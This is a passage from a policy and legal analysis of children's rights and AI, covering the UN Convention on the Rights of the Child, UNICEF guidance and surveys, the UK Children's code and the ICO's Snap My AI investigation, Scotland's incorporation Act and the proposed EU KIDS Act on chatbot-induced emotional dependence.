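Article 36 of the Convention leaves open whether a company exploits a child by profiting from the child's data or attention. The signatories treat this as exploitation in recommendation 5(d), where they ask for children to be protected from commercial exploitation, including within the "prevailing digital business model" that makes money from their data, attention and online activity. They apply this protection to training AI systems on children's data without consent, a practice that general comment No. 25 does not mention.

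The condition "without consent" weakens the demand. If training a model on a girl's diary entries exploits her, her father's consent doesn't make it acceptable, just as a parent's permission doesn't make hazardous work acceptable under article 32. Consent is also impractical for family photographs that a developer copies from public websites. The stricter rule in the letter from 5Rights Foundation and its allies would require a company to get consent and also show that the data were strictly necessary, under effective oversight.

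Under recommendation 5(b), AI systems should obtain "informed consent from parents or other caregivers" before they collect or process a child's personal data, with no allowance for the child's age. This conflicts with paragraph 71 of the Committee's 2021 general comment No. 25, under which either the child or the parent may consent, depending on the child's age and evolving capacity. Under the 2021 text, a seventeen-year-old who wants to ask a chatbot whether he might be gay, and who fears his parents' reaction, can consent to the processing himself. On a literal reading of 5(b), his parents must consent first, so they learn that he uses the service.

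This may be an oversight, since the signatories recall general comment No. 25 in their opening paragraphs and describe children as gradually becoming able to exercise their rights independently of adults. The 2021 rule is the better one, though a literal reading would suit governments that are wary of children's own consent, such as Iraq's. Neither document is law, so the later one doesn't repeal the earlier, and article 5 of the Convention ties parental guidance to children's evolving capacities. Recommendation 5(b) makes sense for a six-year-old, but a State that applied it to every seventeen-year-old would have to justify the intrusion on their privacy under article 16.

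Recommendation 6(b) brings the right to development into decisions about AI. The best interests of the child should aim at the full enjoyment of all the Convention's rights and at the child's holistic development, with the same six aspects that the Committee listed in 2003. An education ministry, for example, could not defend a reading program by citing test scores alone if the program replaced the group work in which children learn to get on with each other. The ministry would also have to hear the pupils and give their opinions due weight. Where rights seem to compete, recommendation 6(a) calls for States to follow due process, without ranking the rights.

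### UNICEF's ten requirements

UNICEF writes more practical advice than the Committee, which is the Convention's official interpreter. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, which reached version 3.0 in December 2025, has ten requirements for governments and companies. The 2021 version, which the UN Innovation Network's *Policy Guidance on AI for Children* summarises, had nine.

| Version 3.0 (2025) | Closest requirement in 2021 |
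|---|---|
| 1. Regulatory frameworks, oversight and compliance | None |
| 2. Safety | Safety (fifth) |
| 3. Data and privacy | Data and privacy (fourth) |
| 4. Non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness and non-discrimination (third) |
| 5. Transparency, explainability and accountability | The same (sixth) |
| 6. Respect for human and child rights through responsible AI practice | Knowledge of AI and children's rights for governments and businesses (seventh) |
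| 7. Best interests, development and well-being | Development and well-being (first) |
| 8. Inclusion of and for children | The same (second) |
| 9. Preparing and skilling children for developments in AI | Preparing children (eighth) |
| 10. An enabling environment | The same (ninth) |

The main change, at the top of UNICEF's 2025 list, is a call for someone to check what governments and companies do. In 2021 UNICEF asked them to learn about children's rights, and it still does. Children's development moved from first to seventh on the list, although the order may not reflect priority. UNICEF also added material on AI companions, child labour in the supply chain, abuse images in training data, environmental damage and armed conflict.

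The seventh requirement will be the hardest to check. UNICEF says on its project page, *AI for children*, that evidence is lacking on how AI affects children's social, emotional and cognitive development. It has better information on how many children use AI.

### UNICEF's estimates of children's AI use

In a statement of 30 June 2026, *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults*, UNICEF estimated that at least 20 million children in ten countries had used AI. About 13 million had used it for learning and homework, and more than 2 million for advice on things that worried them.

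UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) describes household surveys by UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos. They surveyed roughly 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 and 1,000 parents or caregivers in each of Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia. On average, 38 per cent of the children had used AI at least once, compared with 12 per cent of the adults. The share of children ranged from 18 to 50 per cent across the countries. To estimate the total number of users, UNICEF scaled up these shares using population figures and estimates of internet use.

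Two of the statement's claims are easy to misread. UNICEF writes that "1 in 10" children turn to AI for advice about worries, but the survey found this among 11 per cent of the children who use AI, or roughly 4 per cent of all those surveyed. UNICEF also says in the headline that children are adopting AI three times faster than adults, but the survey measured how many had ever used it, not how quickly they took it up.

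The surveys also ended in early 2025, so they probably understate use today. UNICEF Innocenti cites later research in which about seven in ten European children had used generative AI, and 64 per cent of American teenagers had used chatbots. In the ten-country surveys, homework was the most common reason for using AI, given by 60 per cent of child users, but some children also take their worries to AI. A company that builds a homework chatbot should therefore expect children to tell it about their worries as well as ask for help with homework.

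### A child rights impact assessment, worked through

The Joint Statement says both governments and companies should carry out child rights impact assessments. The assessor describes the product and its likely users, lists the rights it affects and gathers evidence, including from children. The next steps are to judge the severity of each effect, change the design, publish the findings and repeat the assessment after release. A safety test looks only for harm, but this assessment also considers how children benefit from the product and what they would lose through a poorly designed protective measure.

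A hypothetical company plans to sell a homework chatbot for ages 13 to 17. In the first design, the chatbot solves any problem a pupil types in, stores every conversation and sends an evening reminder to keep up a "streak" of daily use. The company intends to train its next model on the conversations.

The rights at stake include education, development, privacy, rest and protection from exploitation. The program also serves the right to information, especially for pupils whose parents can't help with algebra. The right to life is at stake too, because pupils may type in their worries. If the company has 100,000 users and they behave like the AI users in UNICEF's survey, about 11,000 will ask for advice about something that troubles them. The share may be lower for a program sold as a homework aid, but even one per cent would be 1,000 children.

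The company could gather evidence by giving one group of pupils full solutions and another group hints, then testing both two weeks later without the chatbot. Adult testers could pose as distressed teenagers to avoid exposing real teenagers to harmful replies. Interviews with pupils would show what they find helpful and what they would hate their parents or teachers to read.

The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the signatories cite, judge severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Suppose the evidence came out like this:

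| Rights (articles) | Finding | Severity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and health (6, 24) | The program treats a message about self-harm as an essay topic | Few children, possibly fatal, irreversible | It stops tutoring, shows a local helpline and offers a trained person |
| Education and development (6, 29) | Pupils who get full solutions remember less | Most users, moderate, reversible if caught early | It gives hints first and a solution after an attempt |
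| Privacy and exploitation (16, 36) | Family secrets enter the training data | All users, hard to reverse after training | No training on conversations, and deletion after the school year |
| Rest and play (31) | Reminders keep pupils online in the evening | Many users, mild, reversible | No reminders or streaks |
| Non-discrimination (2) | More wrong answers in a minority language | A small group, moderate, reversible | No sale for that language until accuracy improves |

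The self-harm finding comes first although it concerns the fewest children. It also brings two rights into conflict, because the program has to analyse private messages to recognise a child in danger. Automatic alerts to parents would protect some children but endanger others, such as a girl whose father beats her. The company might alert an adult only when a child's life seems to be in immediate danger, and choose that adult with care. Evolving capacities also matter for the hints, since a seventeen-year-old revising for an exam could reasonably switch them off but a thirteen-year-old could not.

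The company would publish a full assessment for regulators and researchers and a short one that a thirteen-year-old can understand. Both should list the changes the company rejected and explain why. The company would repeat the assessment six months after release, and earlier if it changed the model, added a voice or learned of a serious incident. If pupils given hints still remembered no more than pupils given full solutions, the design would have to change again. The assessment must also be able to end in a decision not to release the product.

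Companies have reasons to avoid testing and candid publication. In July 2026 UNICEF held a workshop for 27 experts, some of them from 14 businesses. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) records their complaints that testing takes time, delays the launch and may create legal exposure, and that candid publication invites lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. UNICEF offers companies a step-by-step guide and a spreadsheet, but a competitor that publishes nothing still has an advantage. A law requiring every company to publish would remove that advantage.

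### Sexual images of children

Most of these duties leave governments a choice of means, but they have much less choice over AI-generated sexual images of children. Article 34 of the Convention requires States to protect children from sexual exploitation, and an Optional Protocol of 2000 obliges the States that ratified it to criminalise producing and distributing child pornography. The protocol defines this as a representation "by whatever means", including of simulated acts, so it covers a computer-made sexual image of a real child. The law on images of wholly invented children is less settled. Recommendation 4(b) of the Joint Statement asks States explicitly to criminalise AI-generated and AI-modified abuse material.

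UNICEF USA's *UNICEF Urges Action to Protect Children from AI-Generated Sexual Content* reports, based on survey data, that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. In some of the countries, this happened to one child in 25.

In early January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children, many of which appeared on the social network X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission did so on 26 January. These measures targeted the company, and a criminal law that punishes only users would not have been enough. UNICEF Innocenti therefore recommends safety tests before powerful models are released, as well as criminal penalties. Some offenders are children,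 such as a boy who makes an image of a classmate. A State can make his act a crime and still respond with support and education.

### From the Global Dialogue to the Human Rights Council

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to UNICEF, the Secretary-General said that "no child should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI", and a Global Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI was launched at the meeting. In a preliminary report, the UN's independent scientific panel recognised that the general risks of AI are greater for children.

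CRIN's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* reports that more than 100 organisations asked governments for a tougher rule, under which companies would have to prove with independent evidence that an AI system is safe and respects children's rights before it reaches or affects any child. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Children are not test subjects*, the Joint Statement contains a similar rule that untested systems "must never" interact with children. The recommendations on company responsibility and child safety contain no such ban, but call for regular audits, impact assessments and testing from companies.

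The campaigners are right that a company is a poor judge of the safety of products it sells. An independent laboratory could establish before release whether a chatbot engages in sexual role-play or mishandles talk of suicide, but not whether three years of use would leave a child less able to make friends. Requiring proof that it would not would amount to a ban for years, which the State would have to justify against children's right to information. A workable law would require independent tests for the failures a laboratory can find, and follow-up studies for the effects on development.

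According to ITU, the UN human rights office has been consulting throughout 2026 on options for a global framework on child online safety. It will present them in March 2027 to the Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental body on human rights. Governments can then agree on help with applying the existing rules or begin work on new ones. The next Global Dialogue follows in New York in May.

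## The United Kingdom: a regulator and public bodies with duties under the Convention

The United Kingdom has ratified the Convention, but a child there cannot normally sue over a breach of it. Ratification binds the UK government internationally but, unlike in some countries, does not make a treaty part of national law. Judges apply a treaty directly only if a legislature has passed an Act giving it domestic force. Norway and Sweden have passed such laws for the Convention. The Westminster Parliament has not, although it has told one regulator to take the Convention into account. The Scottish Parliament has gone much further within its limited powers. In her study of general comment No. 25, Sylwander lists incorporation into national law as one of the conditions that help the comment take effect, and weak enforcement as one of the obstacles.

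### The Age Appropriate Design Code

Section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* required the Information Commissioner, who heads the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), to write a code on the design of online services that children are likely to use. The Commissioner had to consult children, parents and child development experts, among others, and "have regard" to children's different needs at different ages and to the UK's obligations under the Convention. The Act defines age-appropriate design as designing services so that they are appropriate for children and meet their "development needs", a phrase close to the wording of article 6(2) of the Convention.

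A duty to have regard is fairly weak. The Commissioner must consider the Convention properly but may depart from it. Section 123 also imposes the duty only for writing or amending the code, so it doesn't cover later decisions about whether to investigate or fine a company.

The Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's code, contains 15 standards and protects everyone under 18. Companies have had to follow it since 2 September 2021, after a 12-month transition. Under the first standard, the people who design a service should treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration. The ICO's *Best interests of the child* takes this test from article 3 of the Convention.

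The other standards are more specific. The table applies some of them to the hypothetical fifteen-year-old who confides in an AI companion. It uses the summaries in *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, official guidance for businesses in Northern Ireland.

| Standard | Requirement | Likely effect on the AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | High privacy, unless a compelling child-focused reason justifies less | Her conversations start out private |
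| Data minimisation | Collect and keep only what the service needs | The company needs a reason to store what she wrote about her parents' divorce |
| Data sharing | Only for a compelling reason based on her best interests | Her conversations don't go to data brokers |
| Profiling | Off by default, with safeguards if she turns it on | The company builds no profile of her moods |
| Parental controls | Tell the child, and show when monitoring is active | She can see when her parents are monitoring her |
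| Nudge techniques | No encouragement to give unnecessary data or weaken privacy | The program doesn't coax her into revealing more |
| Detrimental use | No use of her data that harms her or goes against official advice | Possibly no message urging her to stay |

The message that appears whenever she tries to log off falls outside the standard on nudges, which concerns only data and privacy settings. The ICO would have to rely on the standard on detrimental use. Its guidance on that standard, *Detrimental use of data*, discusses reward loops, continuous scrolling, notifications and auto-play as ways to keep children online. The guidance acknowledges that the government has no formal position on their effects, but cites the UK's Chief Medical Officers, who recommended a precautionary approach and the removal of "addictive capabilities". Because the standard relies on official advice, it can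 become stricter without an amendment to the code. But a company could argue that advice about scrolling and auto-play does not apply to a chatbot that begs a child to stay.

The code also covers only the use of personal data. The program plainly uses the girl's data if it searches its record of what she has confided for the words most likely to keep her talking. Its tendency to agree with nearly everything she writes is harder to challenge under the code, although the company does process her messages to produce each reply.

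Section 123 excludes "preventive or counselling services", so a company might try to escape the rules by marketing an AI companion as emotional support. The Committee's exemption for online counselling creates the same risk.

According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the code creates no obligations of its own, but it is the ICO's main means of judging whether a company complies with the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law. Courts must take the code into account in relevant cases. Breaches of the UK GDPR can cost a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

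### An amended law and an old code

Section 81 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, strengthened the law behind the code. A company whose service children are likely to use must now take account of how it can best protect and support them, and of their different needs "at different ages and at different stages of development". 5Rights Foundation's *New UK data law* credits the amendment to Baroness Kidron, its honorary president. Unlike section 123, which puts a duty on the Commissioner, section 81 puts one directly on companies. However, it mentions neither the Convention nor best interests, and a company may take children's needs into account but still give them little weight.

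The code dates from before ChatGPT, and the ICO did not update it when it published new guidance in May 2026. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* notes that the 2025 Act left section 123 unamended. Mondaq reports that revisions to the code should follow later and must go before Parliament. The new rules in the UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026) include restrictions on social media for under-16s, which are separate from the code.

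Chatbots may get more attention in a second code. Since 12 May 2026, regulations have required the Commissioner to prepare a code on AI and automated decisions, including a part on children's data. Arnold & Porter, in *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), expects it to take effect in 2027, with the same legal weight as the Children's code. According to Figueiredo's *UK privacy regulator eyes bigger AI role with statutory code, sandbox* (2026), the ICO also plans to research AI's impact on children, and this research will inform the new code.

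The Commissioner's duty to have regard to the Convention, set out in section 123, covers only the design code. The AI code, which will matter most for chatbots, falls under section 124A, so section 123 does not require the Commissioner to consider the Convention when writing it. The Commissioner can still do so voluntarily, and the UK's international obligations are unchanged.

5Rights Foundation's *Five years of the Children's Code* calls on the government to put the design code into primary legislation. Parliament has already changed the law on children's data while the code still awaits revision, so the usual objection that a regulator can update a code faster than Parliament can amend a statute is not very persuasive here.

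### How Snap avoided an order over My AI

The ICO's investigation of My AI shows how this system worked when a company released a chatbot to millions of people. My AI is in the messaging app Snapchat and runs on OpenAI's language models. Snap launched it for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. While only subscribers had it, about 35.5 per cent of its daily users were aged 13 to 17, according to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024).

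Under article 35 of the UK GDPR, a company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it begins processing likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The company must describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures against them. Snap dated its first assessment three days before the launch and had produced three more versions by 26 May.

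Snap declined to provide its assessment when the ICO asked informally, calling it a "live document". The Commissioner issued a formal demand on 19 May and received unredacted copies of all four versions on 5 June. The investigation opened on 23 June.

On 6 October the Commissioner issued a preliminary notice with provisional findings. The first four versions of Snap's risk assessment mostly rated risks in single words, without giving reasons. They did not examine the risks of advertising to teenagers, of large-scale handling of sensitive data such as sexual orientation, or of teenagers failing to understand what happened to their messages. Snap had written that the risks were "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17, but the first two versions contained no extra measures for them.

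In all four versions of the assessment, Snap also recorded the risk that remained for teenagers after its precautions as "high" and "accepted". A company that finds a high remaining risk must consult the Commissioner before it starts processing the data, and Snap had not done so. The Commissioner proposed to order Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had a compliant assessment, which in practice would have meant switching the chatbot off in the UK.

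Snap sent a fifth assessment on 22 November. It traced users' data step by step between Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied advertisements, and assessed the service for 13- to 17-year-olds against each of the design code's 15 standards. It also identified seven risks, gave reasons for the likelihood and severity of each, and explained why Snap had rejected alternative precautions. One risk, which the earlier versions had not analysed, was that teenagers might rely too heavily on My AI for emotional support, "potentially leading to isolation or loneliness".

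Snap listed several measures for teenagers:

- It gave OpenAI the user's age range so that My AI would answer sensitive questions appropriately.
- The notice that users saw at first use told teenagers to ask an adult if they were unsure about an answer.
- Parents could see whether their child was using My AI.
- The chatbot refused to write essays.

Not all of this was new, since Snap had already told the ICO in July that it sent OpenAI the age signal. The clearest changes after the preliminary notice were a rewritten first-use notice in December and a switch, reported in February 2024, that lets parents turn off My AI. The decision does not describe the switch as working differently for a thirteen-year-old than for a seventeen-year-old, though the principle of evolving capacities would call for a difference.

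In May 2024 the Commissioner closed the case without an order. The proposed order would have required a new assessment, and Snap had now written one that complied with article 35. On the failure to consult, the Commissioner noted inconsistencies in Snap's account but accepted a senior executive's witness statement. According to the statement, Snap had judged the remaining risk to be "medium" but recorded it as "high" by mistake, and nobody noticed the error in four successive versions of the assessment.

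The Commissioner did not decide whether Snap's conclusions were right, including its prediction that people would be "more tentative" about what they told My AI than about what they typed into other online services. He also did not decide whether Snap could lawfully keep most conversations for the lifetime of an account unless the user deleted them, a question central to the code's standard on data minimisation.

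He also measured risks to "rights and freedoms" mainly against the European Convention on Human Rights, as UK data protection law requires. That treaty has no article on a child's development or best interests. The UN Convention influenced the case through the design code, and therefore through an assessment that the company under investigation had written.

The investigation produced a much better assessment and some changes to the product, and Malcolm Dowden, of the law firm Pinsent Masons, warned against dismissing the outcome as "nothing to see here". But the law requires an assessment before processing begins, and the adequate one arrived almost nine months after the launch. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told companies to deal with such risks before bringing products to market. A competitor could reasonably have concluded instead that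 it could launch with a poor assessment and correct it once the regulator threatened an order. Ordering Snap to write a document that already existed would have been pointless, but the Commissioner could have ruled on whether the assessments in force at launch were lawful. He confined his decision to Snap's compliance on 22 November 2023.

### Enforcement since Snap

The ICO has been tougher on some other companies. DLA Piper's *Protecting children online* (2026) reports that in February 2026 it fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590, and Reddit £14.47 million. According to Mondaq's *ICO continues to show teeth when it comes to protecting children's data*, Reddit allowed teenagers to use its service but had no assessment focused on risks to children before January 2025. Reddit also had no lawful basis for processing the data of under-13s, so we can't infer from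 its fine what the penalty for a missing assessment alone would be. The fine does show that the ICO is willing to punish past failures.

The ICO has continued to rely on persuasion with AI developers. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that ten developers changed their data practices after talks with the ICO. Such talks can reach more companies than formal investigations, but outsiders cannot easily check the results. 5Rights wants the ICO to publish what it finds, what it asks companies to change and whether they have done so. 5Rights cites research by Steve Wood for an LSE centre, which found that some companies are replacing protection by default with tools that children or parents must switch on, contrary to the code's basic idea.

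The regulation of chatbots matters more now than it did at the time of the Snap case. Eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, and some turn to them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

### What a child can challenge in Scotland

In Scotland the Convention binds many public bodies directly. Section 6 of the *United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (Incorporation) (Scotland) Act* (2024), in force since 16 July 2024, makes it unlawful for a public authority to act, or fail to act, incompatibly with the Convention's requirements as set out in the Act. Bodies covered by this duty must comply with the requirements, not merely consider them, and a child can take them to court for failing to do so.

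The duty applies only to functions that the Scottish Parliament has the power to confer and that come from Scottish legislation or the common law. Section 6 does not apply to functions that come from a Westminster Act, even in a devolved field such as education. The Scottish Parliament passed a broader Bill in 2021, but the UK Supreme Court held that parts of it exceeded the Parliament's powers.

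Suppose a council's schools use an AI system to recommend which pupils may take Higher mathematics, a qualification that many university courses require. The system uses marks and attendance, and it recommends against admitting a fifteen-year-old boy who missed three months of school through illness. The school follows the recommendation without speaking to him.

He could argue that the council breached article 12 by not hearing him and article 3 by not considering his best interests. If the system regularly marks down pupils with long-term illnesses, he might add a claim of discrimination under article 2. These claims are easier to prove than a claim under article 6 or 29 that the system harmed his development, which would need evidence about what he would have achieved in the other class. If he won, the court might well make the council retake the decision properly, but that would not necessarily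 stop the council from using the software.

The boy's lawyer would first have to establish which law the council was acting under. Much of Scottish education law is in the Education (Scotland) Act 1980, which Westminster passed, so functions under it fall outside section 6. The Scottish Parliament's Standards in Scotland's Schools etc. Act 2000 requires councils to direct education towards developing a child's personality, talents and abilities, in words close to article 29. A challenge based on that duty has a much better chance of falling within section 6. The boy's protection under the Convention could therefore depend on which parliament wrote the relevant clause, regardless of how the AI system treated him.

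The council would also have a defence if words in a Westminster Act required or entitled it to act as it did. It might argue that UK data protection law allowed it to process the boy's records. A court would then have to decide whether a general permission to use data also entitles a council to make a decision without hearing the child.

Section 6 can also apply to companies, because the definition of a public authority includes anyone carrying out public functions under a contract with a public authority. If the council handed the whole placement decision to a software company, the company might have to comply with the Convention when doing that work. If the company only sold the council a licence, it could argue that the sale was a private act.

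The Scottish Act does not cover an AI companion that the same boy uses at home, because its maker is a private company with no public function and Westminster has reserved the law on product safety, consumer protection and data protection. He also could not use the Act to challenge the ICO's handling of a case like Snap's, because the Commissioner's powers come from Westminster.

The design code applies in Scotland. *A step towards clarity*, a response to updated ICO guidance, explains that the code may cover a supplier even when children use its product through a school. The supplier's legal role depends on who actually controls how the data is used, whatever the contract says. A Scottish pupil may therefore be able to complain to the ICO about the supplier and take the council to court under the Convention. A pupil in England can make the same complaint to the ICO but has no equivalent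 of section 6 against the school.

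## The EU KIDS Act: regulating emotional dependence on chatbots

The ICO could examine Snap's My AI only as a use of personal data. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would also govern how a chatbot behaves towards a child. "KIDS Act" is short for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy" (*Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). News reports focused on the age limit of 15 for social media accounts, which is a small part of a draft with more than 40 articles, as Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*.

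Only States can join the Convention, so the EU is not a party, but all 27 of its member states are. If the proposal becomes law, it will apply directly in all of them, with little room to deviate. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' ministers, must both approve the text first, and either can amend it. The European Commission took comments until 26 November 2026 and promised to summarise them for both institutions, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*.

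### What article 14 would require

Article 14 covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that people under 18 can use. Two analyses, by Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, and Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, set out the main duties of providers:

- They must avoid features and behaviour that simulate a personal relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
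- By default, they must not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it.
- They must assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards.
- A chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game must not start automatically or have a prominent place. Nobody may encourage minors to use it, and opting out must be easy.
- Children under 13 may have access only through tools that let their parents enable and control it.

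In the hypothetical case of the fifteen-year-old and her AI companion, article 14 would apply most clearly to the message urging her to stay. It regulates the behaviour directly, whereas the British code covers such a message only indirectly, through rules on data. The program would also normally have to stop using what she had said about her parents' divorce. She could keep the chatbot, because the Commission doesn't propose to ban AI companionship itself.

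Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said when presenting the proposal that chatbots could no longer play the part of "human friends" for minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Article 14 is worded more narrowly and allows a chatbot to be friendly, so long as its friendliness isn't likely to make a child dependent.

According to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026), the duties apply to every user unless the provider has established through age assurance that the person is over 18. Adults would therefore have to prove their age or accept a chatbot with a child's settings. The proposal covers any listed service that people in the EU can use, even if the company has its headquarters in California.

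Dreyer lists exemptions for non-profit encyclopaedias, educational and scientific repositories, open-source platforms and the services of public authorities. Micro and small enterprises must follow article 14 but need not monitor their chatbots after release. This exemption from monitoring is hard to justify. EU law generally counts a firm as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million, but a companion app built on another company's model can reach many children with far fewer staff. Emotional dependence also develops over weeks or months, so monitoring after release is the duty most likely to detect it.

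LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that fines could reach 6 per cent of global annual revenue and that investigations should end within 90 days. LaCasse describes both in connection with "very large online platforms", which the Commission designates under an earlier law. The authorities that supervise the EU's AI Act would oversee standalone companion apps, so the 90-day limit may not help children who use them.

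### The gap in the existing laws

In May 2026 the EU had no specific framework for AI companions, according to Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service. They noted that several general laws might apply. Two of these laws have rules that protect minors, but neither fits a companion app well.

| | AI Act, article 5 | Digital Services Act, article 28 | KIDS Act, article 14 (proposed) |
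|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Any AI system | Online platforms, except micro and small firms | AI companions and general chatbots open to minors |
| Standard | No manipulation, and no exploitation of a person's age, that is likely to cause significant harm | A high level of privacy, safety and security for minors | No simulated relationship likely to create emotional dependence |
| Weak point for companions | Proof of distorted behaviour and significant harm | Doesn't reach a standalone chatbot | "Dependence" has no clear boundary |

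The Digital Services Act regulates platforms that make other people's content available, as the German media education association GMK (2026) explains. A chatbot produces its own replies, so article 28 applies to it only when a platform builds it into its service. The article can apply to Snapchat's My AI, but probably not to the same chatbot in its own app. The Commission published more than 60 pages of non-binding guidelines on article 28 in July 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH 2026), a campaign group, wants the EU to clarify that the Digital Services Act covers all chatbots and to class large standalone ones with the biggest search engines. The Commission chose instead to place chatbots under the AI Act's supervisors.

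Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of a person's vulnerability because of age, among other practices. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator could probably show that the log-off message changed what the fifteen-year-old did, since she stayed online, but would struggle to show that another half hour with the program was a significant harm.

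According to 5Rights Foundation, the Commission's guidelines on article 5 flag chatbots that mimic human interaction because they can foster emotional dependence in children. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a study of Replika, Character.AI and My AI for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that the AI Act clearly recognise psychological damage from dependence, even without physical harm. The Act's preamble already counts serious effects on psychological health as significant harm, so the proof the law requires is a bigger problem than its coverage. Article 14 would reduce that burden by requiring a regulator to show only that a design is likely to create dependence.

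The Commission's Digital Fairness Act, which was still forthcoming when the KIDS Act was proposed, may overlap with all of these laws. Galissaire expected it to address many of the same design practices. It would be a consumer law, and consumer law normally protects adults too. If it banned farewell messages designed to make users feel guilty, the ban would still protect the fifteen-year-old after she turned eighteen, and no one would have to prove their age to benefit. CCIA Europe, which lobbies for technology companies, has complained that the KIDS Act creates "legal overlap and duplication". The complaint has some basis, because a single feature could fall under four laws and several authorities.

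### An age for social media but not for chatbots

The European Parliament's resolution *Protection of minors online* (2025), adopted on 26 November 2025, asked for more than the Commission later proposed. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the demand at the committee stage was for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for using social media, video platforms and AI companions without a parent's consent. The Commission welcomed the resolution in its written reply to Parliament (European Commission, 2026). It then proposed a minimum age of 15 for social media and video accounts, with restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds under a parent's supervision, and no minimum age for chatbots.

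Parliament and the Commission are closer on AI companions than they appear from their age thresholds alone. Parliament's threshold of 16 was for parental consent, so a 14-year-old could have used a companion if her parents agreed. Under the Commission's proposal, she wouldn't need their consent, but the companion would have to comply with article 14. An 11-year-old would need a parent's permission under either plan.

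The Commission's summary of the proposal gives two grounds for the social media limit: the risks on those services and the differences between national rules. The second matters legally because the Commission based the proposal on the EU's power to remove obstacles in the internal market, and national age limits for social media can be such obstacles. It used that power because judging content for young audiences has long been a matter for the member states, as part of cultural policy. Very few countries had put forward legislation on AI companions by May 2026, according to Negreiro and Anaç, so there was much less to harmonise.

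The first ground also fits chatbots only partly. According to Dreyer, the age limit applies to services with features such as livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, recommendations based on profiling, or design that rewards heavy use. A private conversation with a chatbot may be designed to reward heavy use, but it usually lacks the other features. Galissaire accepts that the two kinds of service may need different safeguards, but wants the difference to rest on evidence, "not assumptions about which categories of technology are inherently more dangerous".

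There is a better argument for the Commission's choice than the two it gave. An age limit for companion chatbots alone would require regulators to separate them from general chatbots, but a thirteen-year-old can ask a general chatbot to play a friend. An age limit for both would keep her from using a program she needs for homework, which would seriously restrict her right to information. Rules on design avoid both problems, but they work only if regulators can tell which designs are harmful.

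### What surveys show about children, and experiments about adults

Between 24 and 30 June 2026, the polling company YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17, and 1,138 parents of children in that age range, for the European think tank interface. Galissaire reports that 40 per cent of the 11- and 12-year-olds used a general AI tool at least weekly, compared with 26 per cent according to parents. In the same age group, 16 per cent regularly used AI companions and 23 per cent used AI built into social media, although most of these services' terms exclude children under 13.

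Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14 per cent said that they confided in it. If the sample was spread evenly across the seven years of age, about 280 of the children were 11 or 12, and fewer than 40 of them said that they confided in AI. This is good evidence that some young children confide in chatbots, but the sample is too small to show precisely how many do.

Among young people who used generative AI, 92 per cent said they spent more time than they would like on at least one tool. By type of tool, the share of users who said this was 59 per cent for AI companions, 57 per cent for AI built into social media and 45 per cent for general tools. Galissaire warns against reading these answers as evidence of addiction. The answers do suggest that AI companions are harder to stop using, either because of something about the companions or because of something about the teenagers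 who choose them.

In the same survey, half of the regular users of AI companions reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38 per cent of all respondents. That 38 per cent includes the regular users, so the gap between them and everyone else must be wider than 12 points. But each child was surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether companions make teenagers unhappier, unhappy teenagers look for companions, or a third factor such as bullying causes both.

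A German figure has the same limitation. *Mein Kumpel, der KI-Bot* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026) cites a study by the health insurer DAK which found that about a third of 10- to 17-year-olds feel better understood by a chatbot than by a person. A child might give that answer because the chatbot flatters him or because no one at home listens.

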